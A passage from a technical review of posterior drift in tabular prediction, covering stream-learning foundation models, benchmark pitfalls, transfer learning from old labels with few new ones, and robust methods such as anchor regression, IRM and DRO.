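| 8 artificial | AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| 10 real | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 real | AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |

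The gains were much larger on artificial data, where the drift was stronger and probably more like the drift in training. On real data, the model was only slightly better than ordinary TabPFN at ranking cases, but its probabilities were more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.062 compared with 0.083 for TabPFN. The model can't predict a change that has no precursor in the training data, such as a new eligibility rule.

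### Tabular foundation models on streams

A model like TabPFN can also follow a stream if the operator keeps replacing old rows in its input with new ones. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, tested 16 methods on five real and four artificial streams. The foundation models in the table used the latest 1,000 labelled cases. The table's third column gives results for an artificial stream of loan applications in which the rule that determines the outcome changes suddenly three times while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

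| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy under sudden posterior drift | Computing cost per million predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 86.9% | 94.2% | $26.00 |
| TabICL | 86.0% | 93.5% | $9.08 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 83.8% | 94.7% | $93.20 |
| TabPFN | 80.5% | 91.9% | $16.00 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 79.1% | 87.5% | $0.67 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 69.4% | 88.3% | $0.03 |

Training on simulated drift seems to help, since Drift-Resilient TabPFN does better on average than TabPFN, which has the same size and architecture. But not all of the average gain comes from better handling of posterior drift. One of the largest gains was on the Venice stream, where the task is to recognise the same buildings in webcam images as the light changes.

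The foundation models need a lot of computation because they reprocess the whole memory for each prediction. Choosing more carefully which cases to store has brought little benefit so far. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026) introduced CURE, which discards redundant cases, and reported gains of up to 19.59 points over classical stream learners. But when Verma and colleagues kept the same foundation model and stored only the latest cases, average accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 85.7% for CURE.

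Memory size matters more. In one simulated stream, TabICL needed 60 cases after a sudden change to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a memory of 50 cases, and 601 with a memory of 1,000. Late labels also hurt every method. On four of the streams, delaying labels by 1,000 cases cut TabFM's average accuracy from 86.9% to 75.9% and the adaptive forest's from 77.3% to 67.8%.

### The Electricity dataset and other misleading tests

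Many papers on adaptive models use the Electricity dataset, 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous day. This label often stays the same for hours. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that always predicting the previous label is right 85.3% of the time. Of the 17 published results in the paper, 11 were less accurate than this, including Dynamic Weighted Majority at 80.8%.

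Persistent labels can also make a useless drift detector look good. Žliobaitė simulated a classifier that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts at random. Its accuracy was 58% without restarts and rose towards 85% as restarts became more frequent. So a higher score on this dataset doesn't prove that a method has detected drift.

One remedy is to report how much of the baseline's error a model removes, a measure called temporal kappa:

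κₜ = (accuracy − baseline accuracy)/(1 − baseline accuracy).

In Verma and colleagues' results for Electricity, TabFM's accuracy of 95.0% gives a κₜ of 0.66, and the adaptive forest's 90.0% gives 0.32. Other datasets have the same problem. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' test on forest cover types, repeating the last label was more accurate than every other method. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that repeating the last label is 43% accurate on the original Poker-hand dataset and 75% accurate on a widely used processed version.

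However, persistence can be linked to drift, so it is more than a nuisance to remove from the data. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with drift must have some dependence over time. A slowly changing hidden variable, such as the weather, can produce both runs of the same label and posterior drift.

Most comparisons of drift detectors use artificial streams with known drift dates, according to *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022). These streams tend to have too little temporal dependence. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for this, and adds temporal dependence by letting the inputs follow a random walk and setting each label to the most common of the last five. Artificial drift can also be too easy to follow. On Verma and colleagues' stream with gradual drift, all the methods that learn from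 the inputs scored between 86% and 90%.

### When updating does harm

If the relation is stable, constant updating only adds error. With λ = 0.90, the variance in the example stays at 0.053 however much data arrives, while the error of a plain average goes to zero. Needless resets can do more damage. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' tests, resetting a Hoeffding tree every 32 cases lowered its accuracy on the Luxembourg stream from 90.2% to 64.0%. False alarms also make adaptive forests replace mature trees with poorly trained ones. In Minato and colleagues' forest of ten trees, this happened about once every 170 cases when nothing had changed.

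A model's own decisions can also distort its new training data. If a few chance defaults lead a lender's model to reject a whole group, the lender sees no more outcomes for that group, and the model can't correct the mistake. Accepting a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects would give the lender some outcomes to retrain it on.

Fast forgetting also makes it easier to corrupt a model with false labels, for example when spammers mark their own messages as legitimate. With λ = 0.98, five false labels in a row make up 10% of the total weight, and with λ = 0.93 they make up 30%. An operator can limit the damage by testing each update on labels from a trusted source and keeping an earlier version of the model to restore.

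When a model adapts quickly, the people who oversee it can miss drift. Minato and colleagues ran a monitor similar to Page–Hinkley on the errors of an adaptive forest. With a high alarm threshold, the monitor detected none of 100 sudden changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 points, because the forest recovered before enough errors had accumulated. When they stopped the forest from replacing trees, the monitor detected 49. Running a frozen copy alongside the updated model would avoid this problem, because the copy's errors stay high after a harmful change.

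## How far can old data help when only a few new labels exist?

Constant updating works only if new labels keep arriving. Often an organisation has a large archive of old labels and only a handful of new ones, as when a bank has just changed its lending policy. A model fitted to the new labels alone is noisy, and the old model is wrong wherever the relation has changed. Transfer learning combines the two sets of data, but it risks negative transfer, where the resulting model predicts worse than one fitted to the new labels alone. An analyst has to assume that something about the relation has stayed the same to rule this out.

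### When the better answer stays the same

Under Cai and Wei's assumption that drift leaves the better yes/no answer unchanged, old labels can be uninformative but never point the wrong way on average. With η₀ and η₁ as the old and new probabilities of "yes", an exponent γ limits how uninformative they can be:

|η₀(x) − ½| ≥ C·|η₁(x) − ½|^γ.

Suppose γ = 2 and C = 1. Where the new probability is 0.6, the old one may be as close to one half as 0.51. The number of labels needed to tell whether a probability is above or below one half is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from one half, so replacing one new label there can take about 100 old ones. Where the new probability is 0.55, it can take about 400.

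Random labelling errors are a milder case. If crowd workers get 20% of labels wrong at random, the distance of each label probability from one half shrinks to 60% of its size, which corresponds to γ = 1. For inputs whose label probability is near one half, a crowd worker's label is worth about 0.6² = 0.36 of an expert's, regardless of how many labels there are.

Cai and Wei derive the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee to reduce the excess risk in the worst case. With n₀ old labels, n₁ new ones and p inputs, the excess risk is of order

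N^(−s(1+α)/(2s+p)), where N = n₁ + n₀^((2s+p)/(2γs+p)).

The smoothness s, at most 1, limits how much η₁ can differ between nearby inputs, and α is larger when few cases have an η₁ close to one half. Without old data, N would simply be n₁. The second term in N is therefore the number of new labels that the old ones are worth. For s = 1 and a million old labels, ignoring constants, it is:

| γ | 2 inputs | 10 inputs |
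|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000,000 | 3,500,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 139,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

When γ is below 1, old labels are more informative than new ones. When γ is 2 and there are two inputs, the exponent is 4/6, so a million old labels are worth ten thousand new ones, and doubling the number of old labels raises their value by only 59%. Old labels seem to keep more of their value with ten inputs, where a million are worth 139,000 new ones, but new labels are also less useful with ten inputs. With α = 0, the excess risk is of order 0.1 for 10,000 new labels and two inputs, but 0.37 for 139,000 new labels and ten inputs.

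### Weighted nearest neighbours

A weighted nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this rate. To classify a case, it finds the most similar old and new cases, averages their labels using different weights for old and new ones, and answers "yes" if the average is above one half. For a million old and 10,000 new labels, with γ = 2 and two inputs, Cai and Wei's formulas give about 7,070 old neighbours and 70 new ones, and each new label counts about 12 times as much as an old one.

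These formulas require γ and s, which nobody knows in practice. Cai and Wei therefore also give an adaptive version, which adds neighbours one at a time. At each step it calculates the strength of the evidence,

k₀(η̂₀ − ½)² + k₁(η̂₁ − ½)²,

where k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of old and new neighbours so far and η̂₀ and η̂₁ are their shares of "yes". If the two shares are on opposite sides of one half, it uses only the larger term. It stops when the evidence exceeds (p + 3)·log(n₀ + n₁), and the price of not knowing γ and s is only a logarithmic factor in the rate.

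The adaptive version has no protection if the better answer has changed. In the example, the evidence must exceed 69. About 770 old neighbours are enough for that if 80% of them are "yes", and by then the classifier has used only about eight new neighbours. Even if all eight are "no", their evidence is only 2, so the classifier follows the old relation.

Cai and Wei's experiments also leave out the hard case, a large archive of weak labels. Their simulations set γ to 0.3, which made the old labels more informative than the new ones. In their test on satellite images of farms and forests, the source data were 50 accurate expert labels and the target data were up to 800 error-prone crowdsourced ones. The adaptive classifier did better than a similar method that pooled all the labels with equal weight.

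In *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, Liu, Li and Shang (2020) assume that the old relation is smooth too, with exponent s₀. This improves the rate only if s₀ is greater than γs. With a million old labels, no new ones, two inputs, γ = 2, s = 0.25 and α = 0, a smooth old relation (s₀ = 1) lowers the order of the excess risk from 0.32 to 0.18. In the earlier example with γ = 2 and s = 1, the assumption makes no difference, because s₀ would have to exceed 2 and their theory covers exponents only up to 1. Their algorithm also tries fewer neighbourhood sizes. This nearly halves the work when the two samples are equally large, but reduces it by only about 1% with a million old labels and 10,000 new ones.

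### A simple correction to the old model

A changed lending policy can easily reverse the better answer for some applicants. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow this, but assume that the change has a simple form on the scale of log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)):

log-odds of η₁(x) = log-odds of η₀(x) + b·T(x).

T(x) is a short list of features that the analyst chooses, and b is the list of their coefficients. If T(x) is just the constant 1, this is the correction for label shift, and the bank has to learn only one number. For example, if a recession divides everyone's odds of repaying by six, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.4, so the bank should now refuse the second applicant.

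The method first estimates η₀ from the old data with any suitable model. It then fits a logistic regression to the new labels, with the old model's log-odds as a fixed starting point and b as the only unknown. Up to a logarithmic factor, the excess risk is of order

(r + √(q/n₁))^(1+α),

where r is the error in the old model's probabilities and q is the number of correction terms. More old data reduces only r. With 100 new labels, the second term inside the brackets is 0.1 for one correction term and 0.22 for five.

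Maity and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even if the relation hasn't changed. Suppose the old outcomes were fair coin flips. An analyst who allows for a change in the share of "yes" has to estimate the new share from the new labels, because no amount of old data can show that it is still one half. In their simulations, with 2,000 old labels and 100 new ones, the unadjusted old model was slightly more accurate than the adjusted one when the drift was small, and less accurate when the drift was large.

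They also tested the method on health records from the UK Biobank, where the task was to predict death within ten years. The old data came from 233,810 people who described themselves as White and the new data from 10,699 who described themselves as Asian. The logistic model had 34 inputs and 561 interactions between pairs of inputs. The adjusted version kept the interactions from the White group and refitted the 34 main effects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model classifies correctly. The results for Asian participants were:

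| Training data | Logistic, balanced accuracy | Logistic, AUC | Random forest, balanced accuracy | Random forest, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.671 | 0.814 |
| Asian | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.664 | 0.805 |
| White, then adjusted | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.814 |

The adjustment greatly improved the forest's balanced accuracy but left its AUC unchanged, so it did not rank people any better. The adjusted forest identified 82% of deaths instead of 50%, but classified 70% of survivors correctly instead of 84%. Lowering the old forest's cut-off might have had the same effect. For the logistic model, the gain over the White model is small compared with the uncertainty. The shares of deaths identified are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test set contained about 50 deaths, and the standard error of balanced accuracy would then be about three points.

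### Estimating only the change in the coefficients

The same idea works in regression. An analyst fits the coefficients β₀ to the old data, then uses the new data to estimate the difference β₁ − β₀, usually with the lasso. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in this difference, which sets many of them to exactly zero. With 40 new observations, least squares can't estimate 100 coefficients, but if only three have changed, the lasso may find them.

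Hu and Lin (2025), in *Transfer Learning Meets Functional Linear Regression*, study the case in which each input is a whole curve, such as a day's temperatures. Their method finds the principal components of the old curves, fits the old relation on the leading components, and corrects it with a lasso on the new data. They measure drift by h, a limit on the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients, and find three cases. Under one choice of their smoothness settings, with 10,000 old and 100 new observations and ignoring constants:

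- If h is below 0.06, the squared error in the estimated relation is about 0.003, the same as if all the old observations were new.
- If h is between 0.06 and 0.24, the squared error is about h². At h = 0.1 it is 0.01, which would otherwise take about 1,600 new observations.
- If h is above 0.24, the squared error is about 0.056, the same as with the new observations alone.

Hu and Lin conclude that negative transfer does not occur, however large the drift h, and this is true if the analyst picks the right settings. When h is large, the penalty has to be zero, so the old coefficients cancel out and the final estimate is least squares on the new data. But the analyst doesn't know h, and the theorem doesn't cover the cross-validation that Hu and Lin recommend for choosing the penalty.

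The result also requires the old and new curves to have the same principal components. When this is doubtful, Hu and Lin set aside part of the new data, then fit one model without old data and others with more and more of the old datasets. They use the part set aside to choose the best mixture of two of these models.

### When pooling causes negative transfer

A cruder approach is to put old and new observations together and fit one model. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, analyse this for ridgeless regression with more coefficients than observations in total. For independent inputs with variance one and n = n₀ + n₁, the excess risk is

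σ²n/(p − n) + (1 − n/p)‖β₁‖² + d·n₀(p − n₀)/(p(p − n)).

The first two terms give the excess risk for a single dataset of size n, and the last is the excess risk added by drift. One of their simulations has 600 coefficients, 300 old observations and 100 new ones. If σ² = 1 and ‖β₁‖² = 10, the excess risk is 8.5 with the new data alone and 5.3 + 0.75d with both. Pooling therefore helps only if d is below about 4.3.

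With a weaker signal, pooling can do harm even without drift. In this example, it always does harm when ‖β₁‖² is at most 3.6σ², because the extra observations bring the model closer to the double-descent peak. Pooling also does harm at any signal strength once d exceeds two thirds of ‖β₁‖². For Kim and colleagues' method of adjusting an old fit, the corresponding limit is ‖β₁‖² itself, because the adjusted model does not have to fit old outcomes that contradict the new relation.

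Giving the old observations less weight doesn't help a ridgeless model, because it fits every observation exactly whatever the weights. Song and colleagues show how to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio and the relative size of the drift, and use these estimates to decide whether to pool. The estimates become exact as the samples grow, but with few new observations they may be too noisy to settle a close case. A pooled model can also beat one fitted to the new data alone and still predict poorly. In their simulations, always predicting zero did better than either model when the signal was no stronger than the noise.

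### Language-model embeddings and moves between states

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test with very few labels. They used the three census outcomes from WhyShift (income, change of address and public insurance) and moved models from each state to every other, counting Washington, D.C. as a state. This gave 2,550 moves per outcome and 7,650 in all. As in WhyShift, most of the lost accuracy came from the changed relation between inputs and targets.

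For each move, they drew 20,000 labelled people from the old state. They wrote each person's record as text, and the language model e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct turned the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embedding. They then continued its training on 32 labelled people from the new state and used another 32 to choose the settings.

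The comparison of 22 methods included only the moves in which the best method scored more than one point above the next. The score was the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Outcome | Embeddings best, no new training labels | Embeddings best, 32 new training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The new labels helped most where drift was strong. For public insurance, they raised the score by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 moves with the most posterior drift. This put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost, which had no new labels to train on. For income, training on 32 of the 64 new labels was only slightly better than using all 64 to choose the settings.

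Zeng and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge makes up for missing variables, but it can do so only in part. The embedding is calculated from the same record, so it can't reveal a person's English proficiency or savings if the record omits them. It may, however, arrange the known facts so that a small network can learn the new relation from few examples. Information about each state could in principle help, but adding Wikipedia descriptions of the states' economies improved some results and worsened others.

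The method also requires labelling more than 32 people, because the labels used to choose settings had to contain equal numbers of both outcomes. If 20% of people have the rarer outcome, finding 16 of them means labelling about 80 people at random.

### Prediction sets under drift

When labels are scarce, a model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds this set so that it contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For each class, it finds the score that 90% of past members of that class exceeded. The set for a new case then includes every class for which the case scores above that cut-off. Because the cut-offs come from past data, drift makes them wrong.

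In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) assume, as Scott did, that the old probability of each class is an increasing function of the new one. The old model's ranking therefore remains valid, and only the cut-offs have to change. They calculate the new cut-offs from old and new cases together, using weights that reflect how common each input is among old and new members of the class.

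In their simulations, with three classes, 1,500 old labels, 300 new ones and a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true class 90.3% of the time. Coverage was 81.1% for an earlier method that corrects only for covariate shift and 88.5% for conformal prediction on the new labels alone. The last figure is puzzling because the standard guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds on average for any number of labels. The baseline may not have been implemented in the best way.

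The 90% guarantee depends on the weights rather than on the ranking assumption. If the weights are exact, the cut-offs are valid for any score, and a wrong ranking only makes the sets larger than necessary. But the weights describe how inputs are distributed within each class, and the analyst has to estimate them from the few new labels.

### Which assumptions can a few labels check?

| Method | What has to stay the same | What a few new labels can show |
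|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wei | The better answer for every input | A reversal in a large group |
| Maity and colleagues | Everything except a simple correction | The size of the correction, if both outcomes are common |
| Hu and Lin | The principal components of the inputs | Nothing, but unlabelled inputs can check it |
| Song and colleagues | Most of the coefficient vector | A rough estimate of the drift |
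| Wang and Qiao | The ranking of cases within each class | A gross reversal of the ranking |

Suppose the old model gave a group of cases a 0.8 probability of "yes", and an analyst labels 20 new cases from that group. If the probability has fallen to 0.3, there is a 95% chance that fewer than half of the 20 will be "yes". If it has fallen to 0.45, that chance is only 59%, although "no" is now the better prediction in both cases. Drift is even harder to measure when the outcome is rare. In the Biobank data, 32 randomly chosen Asian participants would include fewer than one death on average, too few to estimate even a single correction term.

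Analysts can also test whether the old data improve predictions, without testing the assumption behind the method. For linear models, *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) presents a method that considers old data in small batches. It uses the new labels to estimate how much each batch would reduce the error, and accepts the batch only if a statistical test finds an improvement. The paper proves that this avoids negative transfer with high probability. However, a cautious test will reject some useful old data when new labels are few.

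Other methods include a fallback. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) corrects an old classifier using a few parameters and switches to one fitted to the new labels if the corrected one does badly. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) keeps an old neural network fixed and trains a second one to supply what it lacks. With enough new data, the combined model's excess risk is at most a constant factor above that of a new network or a linear model on the old network's features, whichever is better, but this guarantee is of limited use with 32 labels.

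Even a direct comparison of two finished models takes more labels than most of these applications have. If the models disagree on 20% of cases and one is five points more accurate, an analyst needs about 490 new labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With 32 labels, the models would disagree on only six or seven cases. Choosing between two or three simple corrections is then safer than searching through hundreds of configurations, because the best score among hundreds will often be due to luck.

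## Can a model be protected before the relation changes?

Without new labels, an analyst can't correct a model, but can try to fit one that will lose less accuracy if the relation changes. The main options are to shrink the predictions more or less than usual, to use only inputs with a stable relation to the outcome, and to train for the worst case. Each depends on an assumption about how the relation will change.

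### Choosing the ridge penalty in advance

Take a ridge regression with one input of variance one, 20 observations, an old coefficient of 2 and a noise variance of 4. The penalty λ divides the least-squares coefficient by about 1 + λ. If the new coefficient is κ times the old one, the best penalty is

λ = (1 + cσ²/S)/κ − 1.

Without drift, κ is 1 and this is the usual cσ²/S, here 0.05.

| New coefficient | Best penalty | Excess risk at the old penalty | Excess risk at the best penalty |
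|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 (no drift) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.475 | 4.57 | 0.76 |

In the last row the relation has become stronger, so the best penalty is negative and enlarges the coefficient. Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty can also be negative in models with many coefficients. When there are fewer coefficients than observations, it is never negative without drift. With drift, it is negative whenever the alignment is above 1, provided that the inputs are independent with equal variance and there is almost no noise.

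Patil and colleagues also show that covariate shift is easier to prepare for. If the true coefficients are random and favour no direction, the best penalty is cσ²/S whatever the new inputs look like, so a penalty tuned on old data is still the best one. Real coefficients usually do favour some directions, and the best penalty can then change with the inputs. In a test on predicting the value of handwritten digits, they removed some digits from the test images, which changed the mix of cases but not the digit each remaining image showed. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all digits to 0.48 without 4, 0.00 without 3 and 4, and −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4.

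An analyst rarely knows κ beforehand, but in the one-coefficient example the best penalty depends only on the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If κ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the average is 0.75 and the best penalty is 0.4. If it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average is 1 and the old penalty is still the best. The analyst therefore needs some reason to expect the relation to weaken before shrinking more, because uncertainty about κ is not enough.

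Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues note in *Anchor regression* (2018) that a ridge penalty is optimal if the new inputs will contain additional random measurement error. For example, a penalty of 0.25 suits a sensor that wears out and adds error with a quarter of the input's variance.

### Dropping an unstable input

Shrinkage treats all the inputs alike, but some relations may be more stable than others. Suppose X₁ is a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ is a blood test that responds to the illness:

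Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = s·Y + noise.

X₁ and both noise terms have variance one. In the training data s is 1, and the best prediction is (X₁ + X₂)/2. The laboratory then changes the test, which changes s. The table gives the mean squared error of the old model and of a model that uses only the exposure.

| Response of the test, s | Both inputs | Exposure only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
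| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 3.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping the blood test doubles the error as long as the test works, and reduces it only if s falls below about 0.38. If the only possible change is a complete reversal, dropping the test is worthwhile when the chance of a reversal is above one in six. If the test can only become useless, the chance of that happening has to be above one half.

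### Invariant causal prediction

To find out which relations are stable, an analyst needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of the inputs to see whether the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs in all environments. The method keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

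This limits the chance of keeping an input that is not a cause of the outcome, but the method may keep too few inputs. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that the method's power depends on how the observed environments differ. If two hospitals have different values of s, every subset that contains the blood test fails. But if exposure has the same distribution in both hospitals, so does severity. The empty subset then passes as well, and the method keeps nothing. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 20 inputs have over a million subsets.

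### Anchor regression

Relying only on causes is also needlessly cautious if the coming changes are mild. Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a compromise. It uses an anchor, a variable such as the hospital or the year that affects the other variables but is not affected by them. The method splits a linear model's errors into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, then minimises

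mean squared remainder + γ · mean squared predicted part.

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ gives a heavier penalty to errors that differ systematically between environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor regression loss equals the worst expected squared error under shifts in the anchor's directions up to √γ times as large as those in the training data.

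In their example, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the outcome:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

The anchor A is 1 or −1 in training, and a fixed shift t later replaces it. The mean of Y at X = x is then 2x − t, so a shift in the input causes posterior drift because H is hidden. Their equations give these mean squared errors:

| Shift t | Least squares (coefficient 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
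|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

The guarantee assumes that the coefficients in these equations stay fixed, so it wouldn't apply if, for example, the effect of X on Y fell from 1 to 0.5. The causal coefficient can also predict poorly because it doesn't use the information X contains about H. In a second example, where H itself shifts, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares however large the shift.

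### Invariant risk minimisation and its failures

In images, no single pixel has a stable relation to the outcome. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It learns a set of features for which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. The practical version minimises the average over environments of

risk + λ · (squared length of the gradient),

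where the gradient measures how much a small change to the classifier would alter the risk in that environment.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with stable and unstable features. In the linear case, even with unlimited data from each environment, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training risk than the right one.

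The blood test shows that IRM can fail when environments vary too little. Suppose three hospitals supply data, with s = 1 in two of them and s = 0.5 in the third. The best coefficient for the test alone happens to be 2/3 in all three, so the prediction 2X₂/3 meets IRM's invariance condition. IRM selects it over the exposure because its average squared error is 0.89 instead of 1. If the test's relation to the target then reverses, the error rises to 6.0, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary regression on both inputs from the same hospitals. Invariant causal prediction would reject the blood test because the errors are larger in the third hospital.

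In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a model can almost satisfy the IRM penalty and match the right predictor on the training data, but still behave like an ordinary model in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the unstable correlations reverse in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero.

The practical version of invariant risk minimization has other failures. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that it can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to sampling error. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that the relaxed constraint allows predictors that violate the original one, and that the method selects them when they have lower training loss.

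### Do causal inputs help on real data?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tabular tasks. For each task, they used published research to choose the inputs that most clearly cause the outcome, and they also chose a broader set of plausible causes. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and former smoking, while they classified high blood pressure as an effect.

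Models that used all the inputs were more accurate than models that used only the causal inputs, on both old and new data in every task, and they did not lose more accuracy on the new data. IRM and similar methods typically did no better than standard models restricted to the causal inputs. Often only a small share of the inputs were clearly causes, such as 5 of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital, so models restricted to them had much less information.

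*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) and other theoretical work treat the stability of a relation as an assumption, and that assumption seems to have failed here. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that, in three of the tasks, many of the "causal" inputs had the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many of the other inputs had almost none. For income, the "causal" inputs with the largest changes included place of birth and race. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables affected the outcome. In their simulation, as in the blood test example, the causal model did better only when the relation between the other inputs and the outcome reversed.

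Extra inputs can also stand in for a hidden variable, which is how Reddy and colleagues explain why models did better with all the inputs. In their experiments, XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with the clear causes, 76.7% with the plausible ones and 77.0% with all the inputs.

Even without drift, choosing inputs by causal discovery is risky. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, simulated 3,450 tasks in which they knew the smallest set of inputs that contains all the information about the outcome. Using this set cut TabPFN's error by a median of 12%, but sets estimated from data rarely beat using all the inputs. Omitting a needed input causes an error that more data would not remove, unlike the small amount of noise added by a redundant input.

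### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) requires no choice of inputs. It picks the model with the smallest value of

max over Q in U of (expected loss under Q),

where U is a set of distributions, usually all those within some distance of the training distribution. One version considers every possible fraction α of the training cases. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, its worst-case error rate is 50% for α = 20% and 100% for α = 10%. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* describes such measures as easy to compute but potentially very conservative.

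Some versions are less pessimistic because they let only the inputs change, so their sets contain no posterior drift. The bank whose model was wrong on 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones would have prepared for an error rate of at most 30%, but the actual rate rose to 42%.

Sets that let P(Y|X) change can make the model uselessly cautious. If a lender that breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8 prepares for a fall of 0.25 in every applicant's probability, it has to refuse everyone, including people who are certain to repay. With squared error, the worst case can be infinite because nothing limits the size of the error. Moving 1% of the probability to cases with an error of 1,000 adds 10,000 to the mean squared error, and larger errors add more. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that the worst case is infinite however small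 such a shift is.

A set of possible values for β₁ can also be too vague to help. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and β₁ may lie anywhere within a given distance of β₀, then β₀ itself has the smallest worst-case error, and ordinary training already estimates β₀.

DRO therefore works best when the analyst knows something about the form of the change. In an example from *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), as covariate shift grows, a general worst-case method chooses the most cautious decision more often, while a method that uses the fact that the relation is fixed chooses it less often. Under posterior drift, the relation isn't fixed, so the analyst can't use that fact. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) cites 2025 work on sets in which only the outcome given the inputs changes. For these sets, the gap between the learned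 decision rule and the best robust one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, the analyst can't determine how large the set should be by collecting more data.

### The TableShift test

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published in 2023, was the first large test of these methods on tabular data. It has 15 yes/no tasks from finance, education, public policy, health and voting. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks in which well-tuned standard models lost significant accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.3 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 for predicting students' answers in new schools.

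The study compared 19 methods, including XGBoost and two similar tree methods, plain and specialised neural networks, several kinds of DRO, and IRM. It tuned every method on data from the old distribution. IRM and other methods that need several training environments could run on only ten of the tasks.

No method consistently beat the tree models. Accuracy on old and new data had a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods, so the models that did well before the shift mostly did well after it. The robust methods tended to lose less accuracy in the move, but only because they were less accurate on the old data. Later results from Reddy and colleagues, with all the inputs, show the same pattern:

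| Method | Accuracy, old environments | Accuracy, new environments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |
| Plain neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% | 10.4 points |
| DRO over groups | 78.4% | 72.3% | 6.1 points |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 6.3 points |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | 59.7% | 63.1% | −3.3 points |

VREx, which penalises differences in risk between environments, gained accuracy when moved to new environments but was still the least accurate method there. Zeng and colleagues also report that earlier work found distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

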